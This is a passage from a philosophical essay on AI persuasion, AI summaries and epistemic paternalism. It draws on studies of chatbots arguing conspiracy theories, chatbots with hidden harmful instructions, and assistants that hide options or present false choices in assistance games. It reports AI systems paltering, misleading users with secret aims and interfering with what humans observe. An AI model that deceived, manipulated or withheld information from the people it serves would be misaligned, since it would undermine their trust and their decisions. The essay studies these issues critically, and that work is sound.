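In most of these trials the AI could draw on decades of published rebuttals, but the woman's brother has none about the strangers on her street. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested argument under conditions closer to his, within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 with such views about the second.

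After conversations with an AI, belief in theories about the shooting at Trump fell by about seven points more than in a control group, roughly half the effect for older theories. The conversations also reduced belief more than a list of 15 checked facts did. Almost nothing was known about the shooter, so the AI relied less on evidence than it does when discussing older theories. It more often urged caution while so much was unknown, recommended credible sources, and asked participants what would change their minds. Argument can have some effect even when the speaker has little information, perhaps partly because the believers have little information too.

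In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the AI wrongly insisted that he hadn't been murdered. Anyone with a phone could check that claim. If the scowl glasses mistakenly made a threatening face look calm, the user would have no claim to check.

### When argument misleads

AI can argue for falsehoods as well as for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it, as instructed. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. In the first experiment, which used a version without safeguards, participants rated the arguments for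 the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it.

People can check the claims an AI makes, but hardly anyone does so during a conversation. If rational persuasion only requires reasons that a person could in principle examine, a chatbot that invents evidence about secret government spraying counts as persuading rationally. It seems better to also require that the persuader offer the reasons honestly, as the friend who misremembered the survey did.

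Honesty about each fact isn't enough either. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In some conversations it set out to defend a theory but, after listing the facts, argued against it. Belief still rose by 4.6 points on average, even though fact-checking software rated only about 6 percent of the AI's relevant claims as false. The AI misled people with true statements, a practice known as paltering, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The friend who remarks only on cheerful faces does the same, but someone talking to the AI may not know where to find what it left out.

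Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide lots of facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to moral values. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. With instructions to concentrate on information, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, nearly 30 percent of them inaccurate.

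The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 22 factual claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI corrected false beliefs about as well when it was instructed to be truthful as it did without that instruction. An honest AI adviser might therefore lose little influence, provided it was arguing for something true.

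An adviser can also have an undisclosed motive. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice on topics like money, health and relationships. Some of the chatbots had secret instructions to pursue a harmful aim, such as steering users towards sponsored products or making them rely on the chatbot instead of their friends. Others had a secret benign aim, such as suggesting cheaper options. Participants' beliefs moved about 10 points towards the harmful aims and did not reliably move towards the benign ones.

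The results don't show that AI is naturally better at misleading people than at helping them. The researchers note that many participants may already have agreed with the benign advice, which left little room for change. The result for harmful aims is more informative. These users could read every word and question the chatbot for at least five rounds, but they didn't know its aim. A person who knows that an adviser earns commission has more reason to ask what the adviser has left out.

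Bad arguments at least leave claims that can be corrected. After the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, a second AI conversation told participants that they had been misled and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief in the theories fell below its starting level. The second AI could rebut each claim because it had a record of what the first had written.

### What argument could do for the woman

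None of these trials tested whether people can be persuaded that strangers are less hostile than they look, so they are only indirect evidence about the scowl case. They do suggest that argument is worth trying, which matters if the brother should prefer the least intrusive way to help. Unlike the glasses, an argument could also address how she interprets scowls, by explaining that friendly people scowl too.

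One conversation probably wouldn't be enough. Suppose it reduced her estimate of how many strangers are hostile by 20 percent, as in the 2024 trial, from 40 percent to 32. With the numbers used earlier, her average belief that a stranger is hostile, after seeing real faces, would fall from 0.33 to about 0.27. The secret glasses reduced it to 0.16, much closer to the true rate of 0.10. But after the conversation she could still tell people apart, with an average belief of 0.47 for hostile strangers and 0.25 for friendly ones, and she could have another conversation the next day.

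The glasses themselves could give the wearer better arguments. Instead of redrawing scowls, they could count them, which few people would do for themselves. At the end of the day, they could show her that she had passed fewer than her view of strangers implied. She could check this by counting them herself the next morning.

Argument will work less well for some people. In *Just the Facts*, the effect was smaller among participants who had already heard counterarguments and found them weak. A woman whose family has told her for years that nobody is staring at her may well be in the same position. In pooled data from that study and the 2024 trial, the effect was also smaller, though still substantial, among people who distrusted AI. The 2024 trial found smaller effects when the theory was important to a person's view of the world. Somebody who has built their daily routine around avoiding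 strangers may be equally hard to persuade.

Participants in these studies were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled discussions with an AI without payment. Changes in political opinion also faded more than changes in belief about conspiracies. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the British study retained only about 40 percent of the original shift.

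Argument is also a poor way to correct beliefs about particular people as they walk past. The woman can learn from a survey that most strangers are friendly, but not whether the man coming towards her is, and he will be gone before anyone can discuss him with her. Changing a belief also doesn't always change how things look or feel. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length. Similarly, she might agree that scowls rarely mean anything and still cross the road when she sees one.

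## When a well-meaning assistant has reason to hide information

The brother in the scowl case shares his sister's goals and still hides things from her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) model an AI assistant that has no aims of its own. They prove that it sometimes serves the human best by showing her less than it could.

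### One goal and two partial views

The model is an assistance game, a mathematical description of a human and an AI assistant who act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the human knows what earns the reward, so the assistant has to learn her preferences from what she does. Emmons and colleagues let each player see only part of the world, whereas earlier studies of such games assumed that both players could see everything. Each player's actions can change the world, earn a reward and affect what either player sees next.

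A policy is a rule that sets what a player does after each possible series of observations and actions. A pair of policies, one for each player, is optimal if no other pair earns a higher expected reward.

An assistant that shares a human's goal can have reason to reveal bad news. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, and succeeds half the time. The computer isn't keeping logs, so the human won't see the result unless the assistant turns logging back on. If she runs her experiment, she gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, she would lose half a point on average by running it, so she should do nothing and score 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked and averages 0.5 points, so the best assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues contrast this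 with training an AI on human ratings, which can reward it for hiding error messages.

### What "less informative" means

A thermometer is more informative than a light that is red when the temperature is above zero and blue otherwise. Anyone who can read the thermometer can work out the colour of the light, but nobody can work out the exact temperature from the light.

One signal is less informative than a second if someone who had only the second could produce the first without knowing the true state of the world, and the reverse is impossible. Producing a signal this way is called garbling. It can involve chance, as when someone rolls dice to decide which letters of a message to smudge. The method has to be the same in every state of the world, because varying it with the state would require knowing the state.

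An assistant's action counts as observation interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world, earned the same immediate reward and given the human a more informative signal. Glasses that redraw every scowl fit this definition, because anyone who saw the real faces could work out what the redrawn ones would look like, but not the other way round. Glasses that only brighten neutral faces don't fit, because every expression is still visible and the wearer could mentally undo the brightening. The definition covers changes to what a person could learn in principle, but not changes to what catches her attention.

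In classical decision theory, a person who decides alone never does worse on average with more information, because she can always ignore it. Adding an assistant seems to break this rule. Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons why a loyal assistant might hide information from her: to pass on what it knows, to learn what she wants, and to keep her from making mistakes.

### Hiding options to pass on knowledge

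Suppose the human asks her computer which of ten versions of CUDA she can install. Only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible. It can't send her a message, but it can remove any versions from the list before she sees it. This gives it 1,024 possible actions, all of which are interference except leaving the list unchanged. She then picks a version and scores 1 if that version is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

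If six versions are available and three are compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list will succeed half the time. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, she will always succeed. She doesn't need to know about the assistant, because any version she picks from the list will work.

Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference, because the assistant knows something that the human doesn't. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal pair without interference. The human can then do any useful garbling herself, acting on the full list as she would have on the shorter one. She can't do that with the CUDA list, because she doesn't know which versions to cross out.

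Glasses could pass on knowledge in a similar way. If they could distinguish a hostile scowl from a squint at the sun, and redrew only the squints, the woman would still see some false faces, but every scowl she saw would mean hostility. Her brother's glasses, by contrast, redraw both hostile scowls and squints.

The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it can send the human unlimited messages without reducing the reward. In one optimal pair of policies, the assistant shows the full list and tells her which versions are compatible. The theorem doesn't imply that the assistant would choose this policy. Silently removing the incompatible versions also scores 1, so reward alone gives the assistant no reason to be open. Real messages also take time to read, and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even when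 an assistant can send text.

### Knowing the assistant's policy

If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. But she can no longer see which incompatible versions were available. Neither list can be generated from the other, so neither is less informative.

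Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which compares whole policies and assumes that the human knows them. Under this definition, interference is never necessary for optimal play, because every game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere.

This standard offers limited reassurance, because a policy can meet it while replacing everything the human would have seen. In one example, a display shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. An assistant that knows the temperature more accurately could overwrite the number with its own estimate. Each overwrite is interference when considered alone, but a human who knows the policy ends up better informed. The second definition can also be oddly strict. An assistant that knows a door is locked interferes if it doesn't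 try the door in front of the human, because trying it would have shown her that it was locked.

A human who knows the assistant's policy can also keep calibrated beliefs, even if the assistant interferes. She can treat the assistant like a thermometer with a known fault and apply Bayes' rule to what she sees. If the policy changes over time, she needs to know how. If she is unsure of the policy, her beliefs about the world will still be calibrated as long as her beliefs about the policy are. Interference makes her less certain but doesn't mislead her, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid calling it deception.

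The proof also assumes that she knows how the rest of the world works, including how likely each starting state is. The woman in the scowl case doesn't, because she overestimates how many strangers are hostile. Knowing what her glasses do protects her from a new error but can't correct that overestimate.

### A false choice that reveals preferences

An assistant may also need to learn something from the human. In another example, she picks one of two computers to run a job on. Each computer is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), made by either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD, but the assistant doesn't know either preference. Later, it must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, and she gains 10 points if it picks the type she prefers.

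Suppose both computers available now are CPU machines, one from each maker. If she picks her favourite, worth 1 point, the assistant learns only which brand she likes. If the assistant instead makes one look like a GPU machine, her pick reveals which type she prefers. She loses half a point on average, because she can no longer choose by brand. But the assistant can then be sure of 10 points later, instead of having to guess and averaging 5.

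Of all Emmons and colleagues' examples, this is the closest to deception, because the human sees a machine that doesn't exist. The tactic could work even on someone who knew about it, because she has good reason to pick the type she wants as long as some of the GPU machines she sees are real.

The assistant could ask her instead. That would be reasonable for a single decision, but Emmons and colleagues are considering an assistant that makes many decisions and would have to keep interrupting her. In theory, she could also answer without words, by picking the first computer to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU". This would give as good a result as the false choice, without any interference. But few people would do this, because they would have to agree on the code with the assistant beforehand and sometimes take a computer they didn't want.

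The assistant lacks information about the human's preferences, so letting it send her messages doesn't solve the problem. If both can send unlimited messages without penalty, she can tell it her preferences. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is then an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't interfere and the human needs no code.

### A summary that prevents mistakes

The third reason to interfere can arise even when both players know the same things. In one example, the human chooses between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 points with equal probability. The assistant can show her a manual that explains which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary that leaves out the size of the difference. Someone who never made mistakes would average 4 points with either document.

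Emmons and colleagues assume instead that she is Boltzmann-rational, a standard model in which people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With two options, the formula is:

P(better option) = e^(β × gap) ÷ (e^(β × gap) + 1)

The gap is the difference in expected value between the options, and β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β rises she makes fewer mistakes.

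Suppose β = 1. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7, so she picks it 98.2 percent of the time. Her expected score is 4 × 0.982, or about 3.93. After reading the manual, she knows the exact gap. She picks the better setting 99.9 percent of the time when the gap is 7, but only 73.1 percent of the time when it is 1. Her expected score is (7 × 0.999 + 1 × 0.731) ÷ 2, or about 3.86.

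The manual lowers her score because she becomes careless when she learns that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues suggest an intuitive explanation, that a manual is complicated and easy to misread, but the calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The difference is small, less than 2 percent.

It reverses for less reliable people, as Emmons and colleagues show in an appendix. The same formula gives these expected scores:

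| β (higher means more reliable) | Short summary | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

Someone who chooses almost at random gains a lot from knowing when 7 points are at stake, because only a large gap affects her choice much. The example therefore doesn't support the general idea that people who make many mistakes need simpler information. But for every value of β, there is some game in which the best assistant has to interfere.

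The earlier theorems don't cover human error because they assume a human who can ignore information. The woman with the manual can't go back to treating the better setting as worth 4 once she has read that it is worth 1. Messages don't help, because any message that told her the stakes would bring back her mistakes. Knowing the assistant's policy doesn't help either. Her beliefs about the stakes are calibrated when she reads the summary, but the assistant still does best by withholding the details, and withholding them counts as interference under both definitions.

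The brother has a similar reason for using the glasses, since he thinks his sister handles scowls badly. But someone who reads the summary still learns which setting to choose, whereas the glasses remove evidence about which strangers to avoid.

### Hiding products in a simulation

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding products passes on some of the assistant's knowledge but keeps the human from using some of her own. Each of five products has two qualities, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one quality of each product, and the assistant may see the other. The assistant hides some products, and the human picks from the rest, using the Boltzmann formula and the quality she can see. The assistant does best by hiding the products that score worst on the other quality, counting any it can't see as average. The researchers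 ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average reward in each setting.

In the first experiment, the assistant could see its assigned quality for two of the five products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, in effect choosing for her. A direct calculation shows that this raises the average value of her purchase from 1.00 to about 1.21. But someone who always picks the best of what she sees gets about 1.33 when nothing is hidden, so hiding four products would harm her. With more reliable humans, the assistant had to weigh what it could convey by hiding products against what the human would lose.

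The second experiment varied how many products the assistant had private information about. When it had none, each extra hidden product lowered the reward. When it had more, it had reason to hide more products, but there was always a limit.

In this game, unlike in the manual example, the least reliable humans gain the most from interference. This is because the human can't choose a hidden product, whereas the person who read the summary could still choose either setting.

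### What the model leaves out

The theorems describe players who use the best possible pair of policies, but such a pair can be extremely hard to compute. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human sees the state of the world and the assistant sees only the human's actions. Its algorithms can approach about 63 percent of the reward that the best joint policies would earn, and it proves that guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable. A real assistant might therefore interfere more or less than an ideal one.

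Free and unlimited communication is another idealisation, and a limited channel may not bring proportionate benefits. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) examines when an AI system lets a human shut it down. More communication never lowered the expected reward, but adding a limited channel could make an optimal AI defer to the human less.

Emmons and colleagues didn't test their predictions on real people, whose mistakes may not follow the Boltzmann formula. Their model also has only one human, so the reward doesn't include the interests of bystanders, such as the strangers whose faces the glasses redraw.

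The most important assumption is that the assistant and the user share a goal. A user who sees a short list of products can't tell from it whether the assistant hid the unsuitable ones or the ones that pay no commission. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could tell users when they interfere and let users override the interference.

### Search, summaries and translation

Emmons and colleagues apply their work to assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can search the web and return only a summary. An assistant that leaves out pages it has classed as unreliable acts much like the one that removed incompatible software. A news app could present a false choice by listing an article it can't supply to see whether the user clicks on it.

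A summary that software produces from a document alone is a garbling of that document, even if it includes invented facts, because anyone with the document could run the same software. But not every summary is interference. A long document takes more time to read than its summary, so showing it instead wouldn't be an otherwise equivalent action. Including a link to the document adds almost no reading time, so omitting the link probably is interference.

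Users can check a summary against the original, but they need a second translator to check a translation. Suppose a tenant negotiates through a translation app, and the app turns the landlord's threat to evict him into a polite request to pay by Friday. The app might soften the threat because this landlord often makes threats and never carries them out, or because tenants who hear threats negotiate badly. Either way, the tenant hears only a polite request and may not realise that he could lose his home.

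Users could allow for all this if they knew the assistant's policy. But nobody can completely write down an AI model's policy, so researchers have to estimate it from the model's outputs.

### What AI summaries add and omit

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its ordinary search results, reach billions of people. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7 percent of the searches and 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The study split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages its overview cited.

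The researchers found that 11 percent of the claims lacked support. For 7 percent of the claims, no cited page mentioned the claim, and for 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted it. In the remaining cases, the cited pages disagreed with each other. The researchers didn't check social media posts or videos, which may have supported some of the claims. If these sources supported every claim they could have, the share without support would fall to about 5.3 percent. A reader who sees only the overview can't notice a contradiction.

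Nearly 30 percent of the websites the overviews cited didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. This may help users, since those websites scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited websites that did appear there.

These figures mostly cover what overviews add to their sources. Omissions are harder to count, because checking an answer sentence by sentence won't reveal them and someone has to decide what a good answer should have included. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit in which the vast majority of overviews on baby care and pregnancy omitted basic medical safeguards. Yet in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's study, health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at about 95 percent.

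Summaries can also omit details that a decision depends on. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites a finding by Peters and Chin-Yee that AI summaries of scientific studies often leave out details that limit the conclusions. According to Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns*, summaries by ChatGPT-4o were nine times as likely as the original abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. Such conclusions were about twice as common when the researchers told models to stay faithful to the source as when they only asked for a summary. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that the instructions a company gives its AI can fail to predict what the AI does.

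Video summaries can omit even more. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) asked AI models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to summarise animated videos of traffic accidents. The models left out about half of the central events on average, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Ninety-five percent of the summaries did not mention that a car had hit a pedestrian.

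### How summaries change beliefs

Sim, Eiger and Kohno then tested whether a misleading summary could change what people remembered seeing. They showed 331 participants an animated video of a red car that turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. One or two days later, participants read a summary that was either accurate or contained false details. Those who read an accurate summary remembered the key details correctly 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 44.8 percent for those who read a misleading one. It made no difference whether the researchers said an AI or a human had written the summary. The experiment tested false details, not omissions, so it doesn't show what happens to witnesses who read a summary that never mentions the collision.

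Summaries also affect opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, others had one stressing harms, and the control group's pages had none. Participants' attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, conventionally a small effect. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page, where Google puts its overviews. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to influence.

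A study of shopping found a much larger effect. Participants who read positive AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for those who read the original reviews, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual purchases, but the gap is large.

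Readers can still learn a good deal from summaries. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on historical events in which people who read AI summaries did better on tests of factual knowledge than people who read texts written by humans. Doing well on such tests, however, doesn't show that readers would notice what a summary left out.

People may also misjudge how much a summary has influenced them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people consider buying four Amazon products for a friend. Participants saw each product's description, followed by an AI summary and customer reviews in either order, and gave their opinion at each stage. The researchers reversed the content of some summaries, so that praise for a camera's fast autofocus, for example, became a complaint that it was slow.

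Whichever source came first had a lasting influence, though reviews could overturn an impression created by a summary, but not the reverse. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had changed their opinion more. Emmons and colleagues' ideal human could correct for a summary because she would know exactly how it affected what she saw. These participants had both the summary and some of the reviews, yet often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

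## Altering perception for a person's own good

The brother in the scowl case never asked his sister whether she wanted him to correct her view of strangers. He could defend himself like this:

1. She has a false belief, and it harms her.
2. He, or the system he uses, knows better.
3. Altering what she sees would correct the belief.
4. No less intrusive method would correct it.
5. The benefit to her outweighs whatever is wrong with altering her perception without asking.

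If all five premises are true, he has done the right thing on balance. A manufacturer could make the same argument about every customer with a similar fear.

Philosophers call this kind of interference epistemic paternalism. Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without asking them, as seat-belt laws do. Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* uses a definition with three conditions: the interferer limits someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit, doesn't consult them, and acts at least partly to improve their beliefs or understanding. The brother meets all three, even if his sister would have agreed had he asked. SoftVoice doesn't meet the third, because its purpose is comfort. Glasses that redraw scowls to keep customers wearing them don't meet it either.

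### What judges keep from juries

The standard example of epistemic paternalism comes from American courts, where judges sometimes withhold evidence that might mislead a jury, such as a defendant's past crimes. Alvin Goldman, who coined the term in 1991, compared this to parents keeping dangerous toys away from children. But Pritchard notes in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (2013) that Goldman recognised the main beneficiaries are defendants rather than jurors. Jurors also have a duty to get it right because they decide someone else's fate, whereas the woman is mostly deciding how to walk home.

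In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) gives a reason not to ask for consent first. People are prone to bias but overestimate their own reasoning, so they tend to see why others need help but not why they need it themselves. A woman who is sure she reads faces well would probably turn down glasses that correct her. The same argument should worry a brother who wants to correct her without asking, since he is presumably just as likely to overestimate his own judgement, including of her.

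According to Bullock, Ahlstrom-Vij allows an interference only if there is good reason to expect it to improve the person's beliefs, and if every other consideration either supports interfering or is neutral. The second requirement, the alignment condition, removes the need to weigh a gain in accuracy against, for example, a loss of happiness. *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good* (Croce 2020) gives an example that seems to meet both requirements. Kate and Jerry are shortlisting job applicants, and Kate knows that Jerry is biased against women, so she gives him CVs with the personal details removed. Jerry judges the applicants more accurately, and they get a fairer hearing.

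Bullock replies that there is always a reason against interfering with a competent adult, because adults have a claim to decide what happens in their own lives. The alignment condition, applied strictly, would then forbid nearly all such interference. In Bullock's example, a pregnant woman called Daphne has decided not to learn the result of her test for Tay-Sachs, a severe inherited disease, and is increasingly anxious. Her doctor knows that she doesn't carry the gene. Telling her would override her decision, but Bullock thinks the benefits would probably outweigh that. If so, the benefits of interfering have to be weighed against the person's claim to decide.

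### Better beliefs or a better life

Weighing requires some idea of what better beliefs are worth, and Bullock argues that both of the obvious answers have problems. One is that better beliefs are valuable because they improve people's lives, but a false belief sometimes does that better than a true one. A placebo can relieve pain in a patient who believes it is a real drug, and a flattering opinion of oneself may protect against depression. American officials have spread exaggerated claims about drugs, including that marijuana creates "crazed killers". If those claims had made people's lives better overall, someone who held this view couldn't condemn them for being false. By the same reasoning, the brother could redraw the faces of his sister's colleagues even if they really disliked her, as long as she would be happier not knowing.

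Suppose instead that better beliefs are valuable in themselves. Bullock imagines someone secretly playing physics lectures to a sleeping person who has no interest in the subject but learns quantum mechanics as a result. Few people would think the knowledge makes up for the intrusion.

The brother can reply that his glasses give his sister both a true belief and an easier life. Bullock objects that anyone who requires both benefits must explain why one alone is never enough. The brother may not need such a general theory, since he can say that two benefits weigh more than one.

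Croce tries to answer Bullock by treating autonomy as an ability that can grow rather than a right to be left alone. In Croce's example, Sarah grew up in a community where everyone believed conspiracy theories about the CIA, and she has asked her friend Mary not to discuss the subject. Mary invites her to dinner and presents evidence against the theories anyway, along with articles on how closed communities keep out contrary information. Croce thinks this is justified even if it makes Sarah miserable, because it leaves her better able to direct her own life.

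The scowl glasses might increase the woman's autonomy in one respect, because someone who is less afraid of the street can go to more places. But she is no better at judging people, and she can't decide whether to keep using the glasses, because she doesn't know what they do. Mary interfered by making an uninvited argument, which Sarah could reject.

### Who decides that she is wrong

Somebody has to establish that the woman's belief is false, which is harder than the invented figure of 10 percent suggests. A survey that counts only people who would attack her will find less hostility than one that also counts people who would shout at her or follow her home. A figure for the whole city may also be wrong for her street at eleven at night. Her brother may know the statistics better than she does, but he knows less about the street.

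On Goldman's account, the person who interferes is more reliable than the person they protect. In earlier work, Croce argues that the right to interfere shouldn't belong only to experts. Knowledge of the particular person seems to matter too, because what someone can learn from a face depends on what else they know. If the woman has had an odd letter from her landlord, she might learn from his scowl on the stairs that he plans to evict her. Her brother, who hasn't seen the letter, would dismiss the scowl as meaningless.

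*On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes control over the flow of evidence as a substantial power, since it influences what other people believe. A manufacturer could have that power over millions of people, rather than the one person a brother has it over. Suppose a million people wear the glasses, each passes 100 strangers a day, and the software is meant to leave hostile scowls visible. On the earlier figures, eight of every 100 strangers are hostile and scowling. Even if the software recognises 99 percent of these scowls, it hides the other 80,000 each day.

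People who don't wear the glasses also misjudge faces, but they tend to misjudge different ones, so one woman can tell another that she didn't like the look of a man. If both wear glasses with the same fault, neither sees anything to mention. If the manufacturer's estimate of hostility is out of date, a million people acquire the same false belief, and many of the friends they might check it with share it.

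### Whether a true belief is enough

Goldman judged epistemic paternalism by whether it produces true beliefs, and on that measure it doesn't matter how the woman came to hold her true beliefs. Philosophers compare a true belief to a good cup of coffee, which is no better if a reliable machine made it.

Pritchard accepts that this may be right about purely epistemic value, but points out that knowledge may be worth more than true belief in other ways, such as in its practical value. If so, anyone who interferes for another person's good has a reason to aim for knowledge, which the glasses probably don't give her.

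Someone who alters a person's perception for that person's own good also needs good evidence that the method works. No experiment has tested whether seeing altered faces for months would correct anyone's view of strangers in general.

### From withholding evidence to inventing it

The reasons for letting judges hide misleading evidence from jurors don't automatically justify redrawing faces. Jurors who never hear about a defendant's past crimes lack a fact, but nobody has given them a false one. *Free Speech and Justified True Belief*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, points out that prosecutors may not trick a jury into convicting a defendant, even a guilty one.

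Open procedures also limit what judges can withhold. Lawyers for both sides can argue about what the jury should hear, and a higher court can review the decision, but the woman with the glasses has nobody to do either for her.

Bullock counts deception as one form of epistemic paternalism, alongside withholding information, disclosing unwanted information and coercion. For example, teachers sometimes present Newton's mechanics as the complete account of motion to make quantum mechanics easier to learn later. This is probably the best precedent for a helpful falsehood. But the simplification prepares students for a lesson that corrects it, and the brother plans no such lesson.

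He could stay closer to the judge's example by having the glasses blur faces instead of redrawing them. If they blurred every face, his sister would keep her starting assumption that 40 percent of strangers are hostile, which is worse than the average of 33 percent she reaches by seeing real faces. If they blurred only scowls and she knew it, she would learn as much from a blur as from a scowl. In this example, blurring corrects her belief only if it misleads her about which faces are hidden. If the glasses blurred only scowls and she took the blurs for a random fault, her average belief would fall to about 24 percent.

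### Less intrusive means

The requirement to use the least intrusive means follows from a common view that manipulation always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Saving a city may justify the manipulation, but if an honest method would also work, the interrogator should use it.

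Much depends on how well an alternative must work. In the earlier example, one conversation lowered the woman's average belief by less than half as much as the glasses did. If an alternative had to be as quick and effective as the glasses, the brother could dismiss nearly every option. It seems more reasonable to ask whether gentler methods would still leave her with a serious problem. He can't know that until he has tried some, and trials of correction by argument suggest that talking to her would be worth the effort.

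Less intrusive glasses could leave the man's face as it is and put a small mark beside any scowl that the software attributes to the sun. She could then look at the man and the sky and decide whether the software was right. Her brother could also ask whether she would like glasses that soften scowls.

### Why helping someone can still wrong them

The last premise holds only if a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. Some philosophers deny that it can when the person is a competent adult, because they think the right to run one's own life matters more than wellbeing. Anyone who wants to weigh the wrong against the benefit needs to know what the wrong consists of.

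Harm probably explains only part of what is wrong with the glasses. They do some harm because they hide hostile faces, and they do more if Fehige and Wessels are right that a false belief can itself be part of a harm. But if manipulation were wrong only because of harm, manipulating people for their own benefit would never be wrong, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says few, if any, philosophers defend. The woman could reasonably object to what her brother did even if she never met a hostile stranger.

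Someone manipulated for her own good might say that the manipulator undermined her autonomy. The encyclopedia tests this explanation with the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to have supported her autonomy, yet an honest way of doing so would still have been better. Defenders of the explanation can say that he undermined her autonomy briefly to protect it overall.

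Sarah Buss (2005) argues that autonomy has relatively little to do with whether manipulation is wrong. Manipulators usually let their targets make their own choices, and often depend on their doing so. An autonomous person might also accept some manipulation, since people value some of the ways they manipulate each other, most notably when they fall in love. One reply is that false information reduces autonomy in some sense, because it makes people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. This seems right about the scowl case. The woman chooses for herself which people to avoid, but she presumably wants to avoid those who mean her harm, and the glasses make her worse at it. Buss's point about what people would accept is harder to dismiss, because some anxious people might welcome such glasses, but that is a reason to offer the glasses openly.

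Other philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as a thing. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason serves them as well as a good one. The brother picks whichever faces will calm his sister, much as he might adjust a thermostat. Massimo Renzo adds that a manipulator uses the target's own reasoning. Even manipulating people towards their own goals imposes an end on them, because they no longer decide whether and how to pursue those goals. This explains the woman's complaint well, but it needs some limit, because if respecting people meant offering them only arguments, it would be wrong to comfort a frightened friend with a hug.

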